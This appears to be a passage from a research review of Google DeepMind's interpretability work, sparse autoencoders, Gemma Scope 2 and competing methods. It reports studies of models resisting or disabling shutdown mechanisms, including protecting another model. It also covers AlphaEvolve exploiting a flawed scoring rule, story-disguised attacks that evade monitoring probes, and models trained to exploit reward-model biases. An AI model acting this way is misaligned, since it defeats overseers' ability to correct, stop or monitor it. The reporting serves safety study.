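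The reply, apparently from a member of the team, distinguished between resisting shutdown to finish a task and a general tendency toward self-preservation that a model acquires in training. The first is enough to explain the results. The two sides largely agree about what happened in the experiment, but they disagree about whether reasoning focused on finishing a task will develop into something more dangerous as models become more capable, which the experiment cannot show.

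Later work supports the finding that wording matters, but does not explain all the resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's study of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, found that compliance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. Some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the DeepMind team's clearer instructions.

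Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a different experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. One of the researchers told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, so the explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not obviously apply here.

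### Probes for monitoring Gemini

The team has also applied probes to the practical problem of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini available to users. A probe adds very little computation, whereas checking every request with a language model as capable as Gemini could double the amount needed.

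The main difficulty was length. A linear probe gives each token a score and averages them, so a short harmful request can disappear in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful ones that score 10 each, while all the others score −1. The average is:

`(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999`

The average is almost the same as the −1 a completely harmless prompt would get. Using the highest score instead would give 10, but among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, one may get a high score by chance. The team chose a design that computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less.

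The table shows some of the results. "Missed" is the share of attacks that a method failed to detect, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless prompts it flagged. "Disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Method | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
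| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines results from nine datasets. It gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and a monitor that often interrupts innocent users would be useless.

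A simple linear probe was nearly perfect on the harmful-request test in March, but here it missed almost every attack in a long prompt. Training on long prompts solves the problem but costs 22 times as much, so a design that works without it is valuable. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the selected probe beat every language model they tested. Their main results do not support this, because that variant had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger claim is that the probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

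The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, to search for better probes. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the ordinary attention probe's error and the lowest error they thought possible. When they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. They corrected the scoring. This was a small example of the danger the team had described, that a system can do well on a proxy task without making progress on the real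 one.

None of the methods is secure against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth. The probes also examine what users write but not Gemini's answers, and do not explain how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

### Training transcripts, reasoning and finetuning

For Gemini 3 Pro, the team read transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which assesses severe risks from the model, briefly discusses this work. The team found some evidence that the model recognised tests. It also found passages that resembled frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading" and an emoticon of a person overturning a table.

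The team had not yet worked out whether training rewarded this behaviour. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an independent report on the released model, describes the opposite error, in which Gemini 3 often concludes that it is being tested when it is not.

In a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied how training changes a model that reasons before answering. They compared the next-token predictions of such a model with those of its base model. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait" that revisit an earlier step. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well by itself.

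This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at determining when to do it. To test this, they had the base model write the answer and used a steering vector to make it backtrack when the reasoning model determined that it should. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. Arcuschin and Conmy found that a model would sometimes say yes when asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, then say yes to the reverse, and invent a justification each time. Nanda told Wiblin that the important question for safety is whether a model could do something difficult, such as sabotaging code, without writing down its plan. In the shutdown study, Gemini's reasoning was a good source of hypotheses, but the evidence came from changing the prompts.

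Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on the finetuning problem in the table of proxy tasks, also under the team's supervision. Their method identifies directions for unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations during finetuning, so the model cannot learn to rely on those concepts. It can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They settled on it after several other methods failed.

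In his December talk, Nanda singled out investigating suspicious behaviour as a promising use of the team's skills. He expected that if a model put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, people would not respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened and why.

### Would curiosity discover more?

David Bau, whose research group studies the internals of language models, replied to the team at a NeurIPS workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) draws a comparison with the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice. In 1600 they were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, which the Venetian Senate valued because it could show distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter.

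Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it is the first intelligence that people can take apart and inspect completely. He wants researchers to use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are. He also thinks helping people learn from AI is more important than catching AI systems lying. One reader pointed out that Galileo was hoping to settle a major scientific dispute, and Bau agreed that some questions deserve curiosity more than others.

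Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. He argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might have an impact within ten years. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

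Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. Another commenter added that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, and says its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But it thinks interpretability already has too much, because many researchers enjoy that kind of work most. After two weeks, researchers are meant to decide whether to continue, and a team can try several approaches to the same hard problem, each with its own time limit.

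The field's history gives both sides some support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists findings that later improved AI systems, including induction heads, which helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. Researchers discovered induction heads without needing a proxy task. But improving models is a different goal from making them safer, and Nanda had used a similar example in 2023 to illustrate how interpretability might speed up AI development.

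### The case for full understanding

Four days after the team's post, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, defended the original goal of full understanding in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives only a little information and the result may be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which can quickly reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao argues that it would be most useful when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might for a model that hides its intentions.

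He also argues that if developers do not know why a safety method works, they will not know when it is about to fail. He thinks a method they understand is more likely to keep working on new kinds of model, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails.

Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

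Gao points to progress on weaker versions of the goal. The indirect-object circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only by training new models with very sparse connections, a method that cannot scale to leading models by itself. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

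A commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible, because a large model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to each question would not solve this, since something elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer. Researchers could settle for explanations that are probably right, but self-repair makes even these difficult. If they did settle for them, it is unclear how the ambitious approach would differ from the pragmatic one.

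A supporter of Gao's position gave perhaps the best argument for continuing. If developers use a probe to detect deception and keep adjusting the model until the probe stops responding, they may end up with a model that deceives in a way the probe cannot detect. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause and be harder for the model to evade. The supporter accepted that the work could take ten years, perhaps with AI systems doing much of it.

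Google DeepMind does not want ambitious research to stop. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and would welcome a complex method that succeeded on an important task. It would judge such research by results on tasks, while Gao would also count progress on measures of the explanations themselves. The team's experience with SAEs is a reason to be cautious about such measures, but testing whether an explanation can replace part of the model is more demanding than the sparsity and reconstruction scores the team used in 2024. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important but misses something else.

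Other critics thought the team had changed course too late. Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

Interpretability can be judged by what it teaches people about a model or by how much it improves a measured result. In the 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that a compromise between the two may be worse than either. Studying internals takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach makes it compete with methods that skip this work. Yogesh predicts that, over time, only projects that beat the simpler methods will survive, whether or not they explain anything.

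Yogesh's main example is a technique that trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Users cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may describe content that the activation does not contain. He thinks the technique may therefore fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

Google DeepMind's team had already answered part of this objection in its post. A proxy task can test understanding directly, as the search for a planted goal does. If a project aims to explain something, the task can be to make a surprising prediction and check it, and beating other methods matters less. The study of reasoning models, for example, used its hybrid model to test an explanation, so the researchers did not need to show that their way of comparing the two models was the best available.

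The team's own priorities nevertheless partly support the worry. It wrote that studying current models would contribute to safety mostly by producing better methods, because facts about today's models are unlikely to apply directly to future ones. It valued the discovery of latents for known and unknown entities mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration, and less for what it showed about hallucination.

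## Gemma Scope 2 and sparse autoencoder research since the decision

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, almost nine months after the team stopped prioritizing SAE research and less than three weeks after it announced its pragmatic approach. The team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized fundamental SAE research but still hoped others would find the suite useful.

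The technical paper gives two more reasons. Researchers had recently been using SAEs much more to study models' behaviour and trace circuits, and the team was encouraged by what outsiders had done with the first suite. Few outside groups could afford to train such a suite themselves. Google DeepMind also lists problems it hopes others will take up. It favours large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour, and is "less excited" about new SAE designs.

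### Contents

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base version and a chat version. The suite covers every layer of all ten models, whereas the first suite covered the largest Gemma 2 model only at selected layers. Each layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, and transcoders that imitate the MLP layer. The SAEs and transcoders come in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and two levels of sparsity. The team trained more versions at four layers of each model, including residual stream SAEs with a million latents.

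Google DeepMind puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and the total size of the trained tools at over 1 trillion parameters. Wide dictionaries add up quickly. On activations with 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, the encoder and decoder of one 262,144-latent SAE contain:

`2 × 262,144 × 3,584 ≈ 1.9 billion weights`

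About 530 SAEs of this size would reach a trillion.

Some press coverage misidentified the models that Gemma Scope 2 is for. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* opens by describing tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models", although it correctly names Gemma 3 later. Gemini 3 is Google's commercial model, and outsiders cannot download its weights or record its activations. As an example of what large models can do, Google DeepMind's announcement mentions a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible route to a cancer therapy, but the team did not train the suite on that model.

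For the chat models, the team finetuned the base models' SAEs on conversations, as it had recommended in March. It took users' prompts from two public collections and had Gemma write the replies.

### Matryoshka training

The largest change to the SAEs themselves addresses feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes the place of a broader one on some inputs. The team used a version of the Matryoshka method from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored.

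A Matryoshka SAE has several dictionaries, each containing all the smaller ones. In the main experiment the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

`loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²`

The smallest dictionary has no room for rare concepts, so it has to learn general ones. It also has to keep them active when a more specific latent exists elsewhere. In the earlier example of absorption, "starts with S" had the direction (1, 0), "short" had the direction (0, 1), and the activation for "short" was (1, 1). Suppose that a small dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, and that the full dictionary adds a latent for "short". With an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, the two solutions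 now compare as follows:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the small dictionary | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Squared error | 1 | 2 |
| Reconstruction from the full dictionary | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 penalty | 2λ | λ |
| Total loss | 1 + 2λ | 2 + λ |

An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary, so absorption always has the lower loss. With the small dictionary included, separate latents have the lower loss whenever λ is below 1.

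Bussmann and colleagues saw the same effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that had no such gaps.

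On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. They were also better at removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing others. Their results mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

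Bussmann and colleagues concluded that faults in SAEs that many people had considered fundamental might have simple solutions. This is the best technical argument against setting SAE research aside, although their SAE design had not clearly improved probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

It is also unclear how much the method improved Gemma Scope 2. According to the public announcement, the method resolves certain flaws of the first suite, but the technical paper leaves open whether it helps with feature splitting. The paper shows that early latents are active more often than later ones, as expected from nested training, but it gives no absorption rate.

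*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear each time someone trains an SAE. For some SAEs, Gemma Scope 2 includes multiple versions trained from different random starting points, so researchers can measure how much the dictionaries differ.

### Skip connections and tools that span layers

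Some of what an MLP layer does is close to linear. Suppose a layer copies half of its input to its output, and also adds a "basketball" direction when it finds "Michael" and "Jordan" together. An ordinary transcoder needs latents for the copying on every token, as well as one for the athlete. A *skip transcoder* adds a matrix that maps the input *x* straight to the predicted output:

`ŷ = W_dec · f + b_dec + W_skip · x`

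`W_skip` can do the copying, so the latents only need to handle the part that depends on recognising the name. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits Nora Belrose with the idea of skip transcoders. Google DeepMind found the skip connection "strictly beneficial" and recommends it for circuit analysis. The drawback is that nobody has broken down what `W_skip` does into recognisable concepts.

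Two other tools, both introduced by Anthropic researchers, deal with information that persists across layers. If the residual stream carries "basketball" from layer 10 to layer 30, separate SAEs may each have a latent for it, and a circuit diagram will then show many copies of one concept. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for several layers. In the version Google DeepMind used, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads one MLP layer's input and helps predict the outputs of that MLP layer and later ones.

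These models require a lot of computation because each latent needs a separate output direction for every layer it can write to. With four layers there are 10 pairs of reading and writing layers, and with 26 there are 351. The team reduced the computation by skipping inactive latents, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. That is probably why the suite has crosscoders for only four layers of each model and cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes.

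To save training time, the team initialized each multi-layer model with latents it had already trained for single layers. Simply combining them produced many duplicates, so the team worked forward from the earliest layer and, each time it chose a latent, excluded the most similar ones in later layers. In the crosscoder the team examined, the directions still resembled their starting values after training. The single-layer dictionaries may already have contained most of the concepts the crosscoder needed, or training may not have moved far from where it began.

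Work on these designs has continued outside Google DeepMind. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) examines how to divide a limited number of active latents among layers. Google DeepMind had noticed that the number each layer needs tends to rise through the network and drop near the end.

### Scores without a baseline

The team evaluated Gemma Scope 2 mostly by sparsity, reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores, although its December post criticised this kind of evaluation. The technical paper includes no comparison with probes, steering vectors or other simple methods. The team leaves such comparisons to others, and its list of open problems includes finding tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with these baselines.

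Wider dictionaries and higher L0 gave better reconstructions but had little effect on how well a language model could explain the latents. Frequently active latents were slightly harder to explain than rarely active ones. As in the first suite, delta loss was higher for the residual stream than for attention and MLP outputs.

The team also drew attribution graphs for chosen prompts. The prompt in its illustrated example ends partway through the abbreviation for "National Data Authority". For that prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the answer, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. A smaller graph is easier to read, but the comparison does not show that it describes the model more accurately.

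Google DeepMind does not know how much the SAEs still miss or how much this matters in practice. It recommends the 262,000-latent SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents for finding latents related to a behaviour. It suggests the narrower transcoders for circuit analysis, because large graphs take a lot of computation. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2 Demo* lets visitors browse safety-relevant latents in the largest chat model.

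### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied most directly to the team's decision in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept the negative results but argue that all of them come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting basketball players or making a model less sycophantic. They argue that SAEs do better when the task is to find concepts the researcher has not specified.

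Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text. Given a set of news headlines and a measure of how many readers each attracted, it works in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict readers' interest.
3. Have a language model describe what each selected latent responds to, such as headlines about protests.
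4. Label the headlines for that concept directly, and test whether it really predicts interest.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or counting short phrases, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. In other work, researchers used SAEs to find that people comparing chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability.

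Because of the fourth step, the SAE does not have to be accurate. If the "protest" latent misses a third of the headlines about protests, the researcher can relabel the headlines and discard the latent.

Peng and colleagues strengthen the case for the March recommendation to use SAEs for exploration. They also weaken the claim that the field had over-invested, because they name many questions in medicine and social science that SAEs might help to answer. However, Movva had led the headline study himself, and it used the SAE to understand headlines, not the language model, so its success is little evidence that SAEs reveal how a model works. The other main example, Lindsey and colleagues' work on how models plan rhymes and add numbers, does concern the model's own calculations, but Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with a simpler method. They also acknowledge that someone could reasonably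 think the most important problems involve known concepts.

### Detecting personal data

The best result for SAEs on a known concept comes from a product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Nguyen, McGrath and colleagues, describes classifiers that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers trained the classifiers only on artificial messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The classifiers used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one. Those based on SAE latents lost much less accuracy on real messages than those based on raw activations, and they also beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. Smith and colleagues had found the opposite with harmful requests.

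Goodfire suggests several reasons. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier tests, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama handles less well. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, while earlier studies mostly used 32 times as many, so it may have split concepts less finely. The task also required classifying each token rather than a whole prompt. On English text alone, the SAE classifiers did not beat the ordinary ones.

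The type of classifier may matter too. The main comparison used decision-tree methods, which split the data on one input at a time. This suits latents, which often mean something individually, better than raw coordinates, which usually do not. But the researchers also tried logistic regression, and chose the best-performing classifier for each kind of input.

By the standard the DeepMind team set in March, this is only a partial success. A much smaller language model finetuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE classifier, and more items when partial matches counted. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, replies that adding another probe costs almost nothing, while a finetuned model needs more training for each new category. But low cost is an advantage of probes in general. The SAE classifier was 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting a large model with similar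 accuracy, and a probe on raw activations would save about as much. Rakuten did put the SAE version into use, so SAEs have now helped outside contrived settings.

### Do readable latents steer better?

People often choose SAEs because their latents are readable, and assume that this also gives better control. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model scored how well it could explain each SAE's latents, and the steering test from *AxBench* measured how well the latents could bring a concept into the model's answers.

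The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering roughly 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the least sparse.

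Many latents barely affect what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues then looked for those that do. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Choosing the latents with large changes improved steering considerably. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average scores were:

| Method of choosing latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
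| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Best earlier method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the earlier method, but that figure seems to be the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the earlier method's. After selection, Kendall's tau fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

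This supports the team's complaint that it had optimised SAEs for measures nobody could connect to usefulness, and extends the complaint to interpretability scores. But the gains from selecting latents better suggest that earlier steering tests underestimated SAEs by using the wrong ones.

Sparse autoencoders may not have much of an advantage in readability either. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's dictionaries with the units already in a transformer's MLP layers and found only a small difference in interpretability.

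### Descriptions in plain language

The newest rival replaces the dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model at Anthropic. The first copy, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

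`loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²`

Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the first copy is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the second copy's reconstruction is more accurate. Kantamneni had previously co-led the probing study of 113 datasets. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says in its summary for general readers that SAEs had taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because someone still has to work out what the latents mean.

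Anthropic used the descriptions when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, sometimes before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers then traced the problem to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The method also detected signs that the model suspected a test when its output did not mention one. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model's output never mentioned a test.

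The researchers still used SAEs in the audit. In one case, they had rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph made from SAE latents confirmed this, with "ends in 91" outweighing "ends in 92".

SAEs did badly in a direct comparison with natural language autoencoders. The researchers tested both on the kind of model used in the hidden-goal exercise. Anthropic had trained the model on an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and taught it to exploit those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this even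 without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE only when its training data included the planted documents. If so, the SAE may have been an elaborate way of searching those documents, which is close to Marks's earlier objection. Smith and colleagues had considered auditing one of the more promising uses of SAEs, so this result is less favorable to SAEs than the team's own assessment was.

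The comparison has limits. The inventors of the new method ran it, and they started their describing model as a copy of the model being investigated, so its weights already contained some information about the planted study. An auditor could do the same with a real model, but an SAE lacks this advantage. Descriptions from a later layer did not reveal the cause. Search alone was enough to find it when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training.

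The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that were repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and steered the model with the difference, the steering worked about half the time.

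*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that an activation can be accurately reconstructed from a description that is unreadable, or even unrelated to it in meaning. The descriptions stay in fluent English because training starts from ordinary summaries and penalises departures from normal language. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations contain facts that the model cannot or will not state, such as the native language of an essay's author.

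SAEs can help build and check these newer tools. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SAE latents as training examples for models that describe activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used latents to check whether their descriptions were well supported. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers the method for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a warning that explanations may be wrong.
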